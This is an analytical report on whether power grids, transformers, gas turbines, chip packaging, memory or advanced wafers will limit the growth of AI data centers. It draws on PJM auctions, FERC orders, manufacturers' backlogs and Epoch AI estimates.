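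Stricter terms can remove much of this excess. After the utility AEP Ohio introduced a special tariff for large loads, its pipeline fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. Some of the missing 24 GW may have been real projects that moved to utilities with easier terms, so the drop may overstate how much was speculative. PJM now requires utilities to ask customers whether they have made the same request elsewhere, and it looks for firm commitments, such as a signed service contract, before it counts a project in the early years of its forecast.

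Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies to new customers of 75 MW or more. They must disclose whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state, show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for the first study and provide financial security. The disclosure rule is aimed at duplicate requests, but it doesn't cover requests in other states. The other requirements make it more expensive to apply without a real project. The fee is trivial for a data center that costs billions, so the site and security requirements probably matter more.

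The Texas queue kept growing after the law passed. Works in Progress counted 143.5 GW of data center requests at ERCOT in October 2025. The April figure covers large loads of every kind, so the two are not directly comparable, but there was no sign yet of a drop like AEP Ohio's. The state's utility commission first had to write detailed rules, which may explain part of the delay.

Growth or shrinkage in the queue of proposed power plants is a poor guide to how many plants companies will build. Wilson (2026), in *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, reports that PJM's active queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026. PJM had stopped accepting new requests in 2022 while it worked through the backlog. When it began its first regular cycle under the new rules, 715 projects with more than 200 GW of capacity qualified for study.

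### Spare energy and scarce capacity

Grids have idle power plants most of the year. In 2024, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the time. But supply has to match demand at every moment, so operators plan for the few hours when demand is highest, usually on very hot or very cold days. Imagine a grid with 100 GW of dependable capacity, average demand of 60 GW and a peak of 95 GW. It has 40 GW to spare on average but only 5 GW at the peak. Data centers that run around the clock add to the peak, so the grid can take at most 5 GW of them, and less if the operator wants a reserve. The same applies to transmission lines. A data center that agrees to cut its use at peak times avoids much of this problem, which is why flexible connections can be faster.

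PJM's auctions show how tight capacity has become in the region with the most data centers. In these auctions, power plant owners sell a promise to be available when the system is under strain in a future year. PJM counts only part of each plant's capacity, based on how reliably the plant is likely to run at those times. It then compares the total with the amount needed to keep expected shortages to one every ten years. The table combines figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the capacity above expected peak demand.

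| Year beginning in June | Price ($ per MW per day) | Reserve margin (%) | Target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28.92 | 20.4 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 269.92 | 18.5 | 17.8 |
| 2026 | 329.17 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
| 2027 | 333.44 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| 2028 | 325.00 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

PJM (2026) announced on July 14 that its latest auction had left the region 6,831 MW short of its requirement. The previous auction fell about 6,500 MW short, and no auction before that had left the whole region short. PJM notes that the shortfall means thinner reserves and a greater risk of blackouts, but not necessarily that blackouts will occur. The next auction, for the year beginning in June 2029, was due in December 2026.

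The price has risen elevenfold since the auction for 2024, yet the July auction attracted only 525 MW from new plants and improvements to existing ones. That is about half the IT power of Anthropic and Amazon's campus in Indiana. One reason is a price cap, which PJM introduced to protect consumers but acknowledges can reduce investment. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. The time it takes to build a plant is harder to overcome. PJM held the auction only 23 months before the year it covered, so a developer who proposed a new plant in response to the price could not have finished it in time. Developers across the US have responded, and the gas capacity waiting in queues rose by 86 percent in 2025 to 253 GW, but most of it is years from operation.

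High prices also do little to discourage data centers. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity for a 1 GW site costs about $119 million a year, less than half a percent of the $32 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Abilene site. The shortage has therefore raised prices for data centers and other customers alike, and reduced planned reserves. It would become a firm limit on data centers if PJM made them wait for new power plants or cut off those that connected without adding one. In 2026, PJM tried to do something close to the second.

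### What regulators are changing

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, to defend their rules for large loads within 60 days or propose new ones. FERC named five areas for reform:

- faster and clearer studies of requests for transmission service
- protection against shifting costs to other transmission customers
- rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant
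- new kinds of service for customers who can reduce their use
- a way to study power plants together with the large loads they will serve

The operators also had 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation. The orders did not change any rules by themselves, as the law firm Foley & Lardner points out in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They left out Texas because ERCOT is outside FERC's authority. But FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*.

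The regions started from different positions. Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, already had a FERC-approved fast process for large loads. In MISO, whose grid runs from Minnesota to Louisiana, data center capacity had grown by 43 percent a year since 2020, and MISO acknowledged that its rules offered no consistent way to evaluate large loads, according to the law firm Day Pitney.

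PJM proposed letting large loads connect on an interim basis, provided it could cut their power in a shortage if they had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that the rules for cutting power intruded on the authority of the states and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). States regulate retail electricity sales and decide which power plants companies may build, so a grid operator has limited authority to make data centers bring their own supply. PJM must revise the rejected rules and get FERC's approval before they can take effect.

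On November 16 PJM and other operators filed new proposals. PJM's would study power plants and large loads together and cut the projected time from two years to one. Developers would get quick early estimates and then have to commit money and prove readiness sooner, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). Customers who can limit their power use would have new options, including interim service while the utility builds upgrades. States would also see which transmission costs data centers had caused, so that they could bill the data centers for them. The other operators concentrated on flexible use, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and openness about costs, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

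PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. If FERC approves the plan by then and PJM begins the first one-year review immediately, the results would arrive in spring 2028, and some projects would still have to wait for upgrades. The plan is therefore unlikely to speed up many connections before 2028, except perhaps through interim service.

Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues on behalf of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large customers, that the plan's combined queue would slow the connection of both power plants and customers. This could plausibly happen because if a data center in a joint study withdrew, PJM might have to restudy the plants too. Data center requests are at least as speculative as those for plants. The risk of delay would depend largely on whether the stricter entry requirements removed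 weak projects before the main study began.

PJM also has a fast track for power plants, which FERC approved in June. PJM will consider up to ten requests a year for two years, from plants of at least 250 MW that can open within three years (Howland 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Twenty plants of the minimum size would add 5 GW, less than the shortfall in the July auction, and few would open before 2029. A quicker review lets developers reach construction sooner, but they still need turbines, and utilities still need transformers.

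## Why are transformers and gas turbines scarce, and how fast can supply grow?

A project that gets through its grid studies still needs heavy equipment that few companies make. Large power transformers and large gas turbines have had some of the longest waits. Manufacturers of both are expanding, but mostly inside existing factories, because an earlier boom in gas plants ended badly for them.

### Transformers

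Electric power is voltage multiplied by current, and the power a wire loses as heat rises with the square of the current. A utility that raises the voltage tenfold can send the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the losses. Grids therefore carry electricity over long distances at hundreds of thousands of volts and lower the voltage near the customer.

A transformer changes voltage using two copper coils around a shared steel core. Alternating current in the first coil keeps reversing the core's magnetism, which creates a voltage in the second. The ratio of the voltages equals the ratio of turns in the coils, so 1,000 turns in the first coil and 100 in the second bring 345,000 volts down to 34,500. A 1 GW data center might need four or five large transformers at its substation. A power plant needs its own, called generator step-up transformers, to raise the voltage of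 the electricity it produces.

Large transformers can weigh several hundred tons, and manufacturers build most of them to order. Each design depends on the voltages where the unit connects to the grid, the surges it has to survive, the utility's standards and sometimes the limits of bridges on the way to the site. Workers stack the core from thin steel sheets, wind the coils largely by hand, dry the insulation, fill the tank with oil and test the finished unit at high voltage. Winders need long training, so a factory can't quickly add a shift.

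A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which mills roll and heat so that its crystals line up in one direction. This alignment means the core wastes little energy as its magnetism reverses, which happens 120 times a second on the American grid. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only American producer of this steel. Copper is less of a physical constraint because transformer makers can outbid other users on the world market, though doing so makes each transformer more expensive.

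Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put average US lead times in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units. It expected the supply of power transformers to fall 30 percent short of demand that year and estimated that their price had risen 77 percent since 2019.

More recent figures from GE Vernova, a power equipment company, suggest that waits are still about that long. *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company's electrification business, which makes transformers, switchgear and substations, had $42.2 billion of unfilled equipment orders in October 2026 and quarterly revenue of $3.9 billion. At that rate, the backlog would take about 2.7 years, or 140 weeks, to fill. This is only a rough check, since some of those products are much quicker to make than a transformer.

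A wait of two and a half years for a transformer is longer than the two years that Epoch AI estimates for building the Abilene site. A developer can avoid most of the delay by ordering transformers before construction starts. But the utility may not settle the specifications until it finishes its grid study, so a developer who orders early may buy the wrong unit. Large companies with many sites can take that risk more easily, because a transformer that doesn't suit one site may suit another.

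Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would provide about 80 percent of US power transformers in 2025. This dependence on foreign factories eases the shortage, because American buyers can draw on spare capacity abroad. GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that it had booked $800 million of US transformer orders in six months for its factories around the world to fill. It could not sell to US buyers this way until it took full ownership of Prolec GE, a transformer maker it had partly owned.

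China has the world's largest transformer industry and would be an obvious source of more supply, but US officials have worried that Chinese equipment could allow sabotage of the grid. In December 2020 the Department of Energy barred utilities that serve critical defense sites from buying certain Chinese equipment, and the next administration revoked the ban four months later. A utility that orders a Chinese transformer today runs the risk that the rules could change again before delivery.

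### Gas turbines and their blades

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades that turn a shaft. Large "heavy-duty" or "heavy-frame" machines produce hundreds of megawatts each. In the most efficient plants, their exhaust also boils water to drive a steam turbine. Aeroderivatives, smaller machines based on jet engines, cost more per kilowatt but start up sooner.

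GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have about 66 percent of the world's gas turbine manufacturing capacity, according to BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook*, which covers 44 assembly plants belonging to 26 manufacturers. BloombergNEF finds that the supply of blades and vanes, large forgings, specialty alloys, generators and skilled labor now limits production more than final assembly does. It also lists rare-earth materials, most of which China refines, as a constraint.

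Turbine blades are hard to make because the first rows work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Foundries cast these blades hollow, with channels for cooling air. They also cast each one as a single crystal, because hot metal tends to stretch and crack along the boundaries between crystals. Few foundries can do this reliably, and jet engine makers compete for the same parts. BloombergNEF cites this competition as one reason it expects aeroderivative capacity to grow more slowly than heavy-frame capacity.

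The supply of parts also determines how soon a turbine factory can increase output. GE Vernova plans to raise production in 2028, and its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in July 2026 that the castings and forgings for that increase would arrive in 2027. The company was on course to have about 400 new machines in its gas turbine factories by the end of 2026. It had also begun hiring a year before its latest expansion so new workers could train beside experienced ones.

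### When a turbine ordered now would arrive

Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that in July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. On the company's earnings call, chief executive Strazik said he expected it to be mostly sold out of large turbines through 2030 by the end of the year, and to have sold more than half of the 30 GW it plans to make in 2031. Ehsan (2026) reported in *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* that by October the company had sold several slots for 2032.

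The order book is consistent with those dates. At the end of September GE Vernova had 122 GW under contract, about twice the 62 GW that GE Vernova (2025) had reported a year earlier. It shipped 5 GW in the third quarter and plans to make 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it makes 27 GW in 2029, output from October 2026 to the end of 2030 comes to

5 + 20 + 24 + 27 + 30 = 106 GW.

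The remaining 16 GW would take up a little over half of 2031.

A heavy-duty turbine can need another 18 months at the site after delivery before it runs. Strazik expects machines that leave the factory in 2030 and 2031 to start up in 2032 and 2033. Part of the problem is a shortage of companies able to build the plants, and customers have begun asking whether construction firms from Southeast Asia could work elsewhere. An aeroderivative turbine can be running about six months after it ships, and some buyers use one until their large turbine is ready.

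The other two large manufacturers also have long waits. Siemens Energy booked 15 GW in a single quarter and had lead times of three years or more, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) puts Mitsubishi's backlog of large-frame turbines at 35 GW. In *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (S&P Global, 2026), a Mitsubishi executive said that delivery times across the industry were five years and that annual demand had passed 100 GW, three times its pre-pandemic level. If orders continue at that rate, the backlog will keep growing, because the world's factories can make only about 67 GW a year.

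Some of these turbines may never end up in power plants. In June, 63 of the 116 GW that GE Vernova had under contract were slot reservations, which hold a place on the production line. GE Vernova (2026) explained at a conference in March that a customer with a reservation has paid a deposit but may not yet have hired a builder or arranged a fuel supply. Because of the deposits, these reservations are probably much more reliable than requests to connect to the grid, which have been cheap to file.

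GE Vernova expects its gas turbine orders in 2026 to cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than its orders in 2025. Some of the increase comes from aeroderivative turbines making up a larger share of orders. Orders in the third quarter of 2026 cost a little over 20 percent more than those in the last quarter of 2025, so much of the rise apparently happened before 2026.

Prices like these are unlikely to discourage many AI companies. If a complete gas plant costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, a 50 percent increase would add $1.25 billion, or about 4 percent of the $32 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the Abilene site. A utility that buys turbines to serve households can't absorb the increase as easily, and may have to persuade a state regulator that the higher price is worth paying.

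### The boom of 2000 and the years after it

The last comparable rush for turbines began in the late 1990s. Several states had opened their electricity markets to independent power companies, which borrowed heavily to build gas plants and reserved turbines years ahead, as buyers do now. US gas-fired capacity nearly doubled between the end of 1999 and the end of 2004.

The boom collapsed while many of the plants were still under construction. Demand grew more slowly than companies had expected, and so many plants opened at once that electricity prices fell in many markets. Natural gas also became more expensive. After the energy trader Enron failed in December 2001, lenders became much warier of the industry. Companies canceled turbine orders and sold surplus machines. Two large plant owners, Mirant and NRG Energy, filed for bankruptcy in 2003, and Calpine followed in 2005.

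Manufacturers had a second bad period in the 2010s. Siemens estimated in 2017 that the world's factories could make about 400 large turbines a year, while demand would settle at around 110. It planned to cut thousands of jobs. General Electric took a charge of about $22 billion in 2018, mainly because acquisitions in its power business were worth far less than it had paid. An industry figure quoted in POWER Magazine's *Gas Power’s Boom Sparks a Turbine Supply Crunch* said gas turbines were "dead" as recently as 2022 and 2023. Orders began to recover at the end of 2023.

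This history makes caution reasonable. A new factory might take three years to build and another ten to pay for itself, so a company that approves one in 2026 is relying on orders in the late 2030s. BloombergNEF warns that weaker AI demand, construction delays or cheaper batteries could leave turbine plants underused again. Manufacturers also have little financial reason to hurry, since a shortage raises their prices and a glut could bankrupt some of them. Strazik told analysts in July that he considered supply and demand for heavy-duty turbines well balanced over the next five or six years, though his company has an interest in that view because its customers are paying 50 percent more.

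Demand for maintenance makes some expansion of turbine production less risky. GE Vernova had about 130 of its largest model, the HA, in operation, and about 325 including those under contract. An HA that runs around the clock needs a major overhaul every four years. The company expects to use some of its new capacity for this work by the mid-2030s, even if it sells fewer new turbines by then.

### What manufacturers have promised

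BloombergNEF projects that announced expansions will raise the world's gas turbine manufacturing capacity from about 67 GW a year to 102 GW by 2030. The three largest manufacturers account for 28 of the extra 35 GW, and almost all of it comes from existing factories. The table lists expansions that companies have announced or that BloombergNEF expects.

| Company | Product | Change in annual capacity | Due |
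|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | Gas turbines | From about 12 GW to 20 GW | Third quarter of 2026 (reached) |
| GE Vernova | Gas turbines | To 24 GW, then 30 GW | 2028, 2030 |
| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Gas turbines | Doubles | 2028 |
| Doosan Enerbility | Gas turbines | More than doubles | 2030 |
| Solar Turbines (Caterpillar) | Gas turbines | Up almost 80 percent | 2030 |
| Baker Hughes | Gas turbines | Up 28 percent | 2030 |
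| Ansaldo Energia | Gas turbines | Up 28 percent | 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | Transformers | Up 50 percent | 2030 |

Siemens Energy has also announced a $1 billion investment program, according to Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment*, and runs its turbine factories around the clock. The shortage has drawn in smaller suppliers too. The Italian company Ansaldo returned to the American market in 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

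Manufacturers are also adding transformer factories in the United States. Siemens Energy announced one in Charlotte, North Carolina, in 2024 and planned to begin production in 2027. Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million plant in Virginia in 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. GE Vernova has committed more money to acquisitions. It paid about $5.3 billion for the rest of Prolec GE and agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench, which makes high-voltage grid equipment. Buying an existing company adds no capacity by itself, although a new owner may use its factories better.

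GE Vernova's record so far suggests that the promises are credible. Its turbine shipments rose from 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026 to 5 GW in the third, as planned. The expansion was also cheap. According to Electrical Contractor, raising production from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80 costs $160 million, which is half a percent of the estimated cost of Abilene. Growth will become more expensive when existing buildings run out of room.

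### How much AI could the new turbines power?

A rough calculation shows when turbine supply might hold AI back. Suppose that factories run at full capacity, that capacity rises in equal steps from 67 GW in 2026 to 102 GW in 2030, and that each turbine starts up two years after it ships. About 20 percent of GE Vernova's contracted turbines are for data centers, and the rest are for utilities and other traditional customers. If the same split holds for every manufacturer, data centers will get 13 GW of turbines from 2026 shipments and 20 GW from 2030 shipments. A power system also needs spare capacity. With a 20 percent reserve, 1 GW of data centers needs 1.2 GW of turbines.

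EPRI expected US AI capacity to grow from 5 GW in 2025 to more than 50 GW in 2030, or about 58 percent a year (10^(1/5) ≈ 1.58). The last two rows are based on this rate continuing.

| Year turbines start up | World output two years earlier (GW) | Data centers' 20 percent (GW) | AI load they can support (GW) | US AI growth that year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 67 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 2029 | 76 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
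| 2030 | 85 | 17 | 14 | 18 |
| 2031 | 93 | 19 | 16 | 29 |
| 2032 | 102 | 20 | 17 | 46 |

Gas turbines alone could support the projected growth in AI capacity in 2028 and 2029, and the surplus from those years would roughly cover the shortfall in 2030. After that the shortfall grows quickly, because turbine output rises by about 11 percent a year while AI capacity rises by 58 percent.

The date depends on the forecast. The IEA expects all data centers worldwide to add an average of about 11 GW a year through 2030, which these turbines could supply. But if US AI capacity grew 2.3-fold each year, as the largest single site has, it would add 34 GW in 2028, three times what the turbines could support.

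The calculation overestimates the power available to American AI sites by assigning them every turbine that data centers buy worldwide. But it leaves out other sources that would raise the estimate. Utilities buy some of their 80 percent to serve data centers, so AI's real share of the turbines is larger. AI sites can also use existing power plants, and smaller engines, batteries and solar panels can replace some large turbines.

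Data centers could also outbid other customers. To sustain 58 percent growth with turbines alone, they would need about 38 percent of the output behind the 2031 figure and 55 percent of the output behind the 2032 figure. That may be possible, since data centers already account for more than a third of orders at GE Vernova's electrification business. But customers have already reserved most of the turbines that GE Vernova will make through 2030, so data centers would have to buy production slots from those customers or order from other manufacturers.

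Until about 2030, the turbine shortage mainly raises prices and delays companies that ordered late. In the early 2030s it could limit the growth of gas-fired power, though that limit would rise as manufacturers expanded. GE Vernova added its target of 30 GW a year only in July 2026, and a factory approved in 2027 could be producing turbines by the early 2030s. Transformers are less likely to limit growth, because waits are shorter and buyers can turn to factories in more countries. Turbine manufacturers would have to commit to new factories several years before the limit was reached, without being sure that AI demand would last.

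## Do chips, packaging and memory limit AI more than power does?

An AI data center with a grid connection and working transformers still needs accelerators, the processors that do its computing by running huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of them but relies on a handful of other companies to make them. Advanced silicon wafers, stacked memory, and the packaging that joins processor to memory have all been scarce. Packaging was the scarcest in 2023 and 2024, and its history is the clearest test of whether investment relieves a bottleneck.

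### From wafer to rack

An accelerator is made on a silicon wafer, a disc 12 inches across on which a chip factory, or fab, prints transistors with light. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced generations, known as 5 nm and 3 nm, and has begun producing 2 nm chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. A machine can print at most about 850 square millimeters at once, which limits the size of each die, the rectangle of silicon cut from the finished wafer. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator gets around this limit by joining two large dies.

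These logic dies need data as fast as they can process it, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside them in stacks of 8 or 12 memory dies. Almost all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Advanced packaging connects logic dies to memory stacks. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries thousands of tiny wires between them. Blackwell has eight memory stacks around its two dies. A mistake at this stage is expensive because it can ruin working dies and memory.

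Testing and assembly add weeks rather than years. Epoch AI estimates that a logic die spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting, then about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and further tests. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the accelerators into racks. Nvidia had problems manufacturing its 72-chip Blackwell racks, and its denser Rubin Ultra racks have reportedly slipped to 2028. But delays to one rack design do less harm than a memory shortage, because customers can keep buying the previous design.

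### How packaging became the bottleneck

Few products needed CoWoS packaging before the AI boom, so TSMC had little capacity for it when orders surged in 2023. The company could not expand quickly, because a packaging plant needs complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study of what might stop AI's growth.

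AI companies also couldn't get much more packaging by outbidding other industries, so more capacity had to be built. Epoch AI later estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Phones and computers used most of the remaining wafers, so an AI company that wanted more could outbid phone makers.

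TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so the ranges below are the analysts' estimates that Epoch AI uses. The growth rates are based on the midpoints of those ranges.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% |
| 2026 (projected) | 90,000–110,000 | 43% |

Packaging capacity has grown about sevenfold in three years, far faster than the supply of gas turbines or transformers, so investment did relieve this bottleneck. But TSMC added about 30,000 wafers a month of capacity in each of the last two years, so the percentage growth has halved. That looks like a ceiling on yearly additions, although TSMC may see little point in adding more packaging capacity than it could supply with memory.

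Packaging also remains in short supply. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. Outside packaging companies were expanding to take some of the work, and Intel was offering a rival technology called EMIB.

Demand for packaging keeps rising partly because the packages are getting bigger. TSMC already produces packages five times the area that a machine can print at once, and is developing versions nine and 14 times that area. A Blackwell package is a little over three times that area, and about 16 fit on a wafer. Only about four packages would fit at 14 times the area, so TSMC would need four times as many wafers to package the same number of accelerators, though each accelerator would do far more work.

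### The shortage moves to memory

Spending on accelerator components has shifted toward memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of their cost rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent. Total spending on these components grew by about $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that increase.

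HBM was easier to expand at first because it is made from DRAM, the standard memory in phones and computers, and manufacturers could convert DRAM lines to produce it. Much of the growth in 2024 came this way. But every converted line leaves less memory for other customers, so the shortage spread to ordinary DRAM, and further growth increasingly depends on new fabs.

SK Hynix expects memory demand to exceed supply through 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Long-term contracts already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). On its October earnings call, the company said that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (Dong, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

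Some of that demand may not be real. A buyer can ask SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the same memory, just as a developer can ask five utilities for the same gigawatt. SK Hynix also benefits if customers fear missing out, and the "sold out" claim includes orders still under negotiation. The signed contracts with 14 large customers are better evidence, since they usually run for five years and require deposits.

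Memory prices are also hard to explain without a serious shortage. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.3 times what it was a year earlier, and its operating profit was 80 percent of revenue. No memory maker can quadruple its output in a year, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices.

SK Hynix is expanding carefully because, like the turbine manufacturers, it wants to avoid a glut. Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판"*, report that the company's newest plant, M15X, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026. SK Hynix is bringing forward construction of its next fabs but plans to open their cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. It also warns that new fabs add less supply than they used to, because advanced memory takes more steps to make and each new generation of equipment raises output by less.

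Competition may ease the HBM shortage sooner than SK Hynix expects. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, which suggests that SK Hynix's order book doesn't fully reflect world supply.

### Why advanced wafers are tight as well

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC was short of 3 nm and 2 nm wafers, as well as packaging, in September 2026. AI used only about 12 percent of advanced wafers in 2025, but that figure combines 3 nm with 5 nm, and most of Nvidia's chips that year used a version of 5 nm. Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin, uses 3 nm, as do recent chips from Google and AMD, and Amazon has been taking more 3 nm capacity. These companies are all moving at once to 3 nm, which has less capacity than 5 nm and where they compete with Apple.

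TSMC is responding with what Wei calls its fastest expansion ever. According to Zhang's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 earnings call, TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way and is spending $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. It has added another 3 nm fab in Tainan, which is due to start production in the first half of 2028, and moved up the opening of its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027. ASML's newest machines don't appear to be limiting this expansion, since TSMC doesn't plan to adopt them until 2030.

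Each bottleneck has taken longer to relieve than the one before. TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity in 2025, but the extra 3 nm fab will take well over a year to open, and SK Hynix doesn't expect memory supply to catch up before 2030. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that lead times will lengthen for AI generally. Developers could once rent the computing power they needed, but larger projects now depend on new data centers and chip fabs. If companies wait for results before committing to the next, larger round of construction, longer lead times slow the cycle.

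Skilled labor is a more distant limit. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that a shortage of trained people makes chip manufacturing alone unlikely to provide more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034. That is still ten billion times as many as a recent leading training run used.

### What Nvidia's doubled revenue means for shipments

Nvidia reported on November 17, 2026, that its quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Data center revenue rose 110 percent, to $107.6 billion. Nvidia could not have grown this much if its supply chain had stalled, but the number of chips it shipped did not double.

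Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025 and will sell 5.9 million in 2026, an increase of 31 percent. If data center revenue more than doubled while chip sales rose by that much, revenue per chip rose by about 60 percent (2.10 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.60). This estimate is rough because it compares a quarter's revenue with annual chip sales, and the revenue includes networking equipment.

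A higher markup explains little of the increase in Nvidia's revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose only from 73.4 to 74.8 percent. Production costs therefore rose from about $15.2 billion to $29.2 billion, or 92 percent. With the old margin, Nvidia's revenue would have been about $110 billion at those higher costs, so the wider margin added only about $6 billion.

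Most of the rest came from more complex products and more expensive parts. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter and that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the following fiscal year. Newer chips are also much more powerful. Epoch AI puts the 5.9 million chips of 2026 at 23 million H100 equivalents, the standard unit of AI compute, based on Nvidia's 2022 chip, so each new chip is worth almost four H100s on paper. The total computing power Nvidia ships has probably grown much faster than its chip count, even with every major input in short supply.

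### One gigawatt in chips, wafers and memory

OpenAI's site in Abilene provides a convenient example, because its plan called for 400,000 Blackwell chips and about 1 GW of facility power. The number of parts follows from the design of the chip:

- **Logic wafers.** Two dies per chip makes 800,000 dies. If each wafer yields 50 good ones, the site needs 16,000 wafers.
- **Packaging.** At 16 packages per wafer, it needs 25,000 CoWoS wafers.
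- **Memory.** Eight stacks per chip makes 3.2 million stacks. With 192 gigabytes per chip, that is about 77 million gigabytes, or roughly $1.2 billion worth at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

The next table compares these needs with Epoch AI's estimates of what was available for chips produced in 2025.

| Input | Needed for 1 GW | World supply, 2025 | Share of supply | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
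| Advanced logic wafers | 16,000 | 3.2–3.5 million | 0.5% | About 210 GW |
| CoWoS wafers | 25,000 | 580,000–625,000 | 4% | About 24 GW |
| HBM | $1.2 billion | $31.6 billion | 4% | About 27 GW |

These figures are somewhat high because they ignore chips lost to faults in packaging, but they still show why packaging and memory, rather than logic wafers, limited output in 2025. The limits set by memory and packaging were also close to each other, so removing one shortage would have helped little without removing the other.

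The same method gives a rough estimate of the power needed by accelerators made in 2026. Nvidia's 5.9 million need about 15 GW at 2.5 kilowatts each, as at Abilene. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM, so if other companies' chips need power in proportion to their memory, the total is about 28 GW. Packaging capacity gives a higher estimate, since an average of about 85,000 wafers a month over the year is enough for roughly 41 GW of Blackwell chips.

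New power capacity is in the same range. The IEA expects average consumption at data centers of all kinds to rise by about 11 GW a year. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that data centers draw around 40 to 60 percent of their rated capacity on average, so 11 GW of extra consumption implies 18 to 28 GW of new capacity. McKinsey's projection for the United States alone comes to about 24 GW a year if spread over five years. Both are forecasts of growth and don't measure how much power suppliers could deliver. The estimates for chips and power overlap too much to show which is scarcer.

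### Which binds first?

Strong demand for chips does not prove that chips limit AI more than power does. A company with no spare power may still want new accelerators, because it can replace old ones and get more computing from the same amount of power.

How customers use scarce memory is better evidence of what limits them. SK Hynix says some have asked for stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12, so they can build more accelerators from a limited supply. Epoch AI also reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship chip because of cost and scarcity. A company limited mainly by power would have little reason to make these trade-offs, because it would want the best-equipped chips it could get for each megawatt rather than a larger number of weaker ones.

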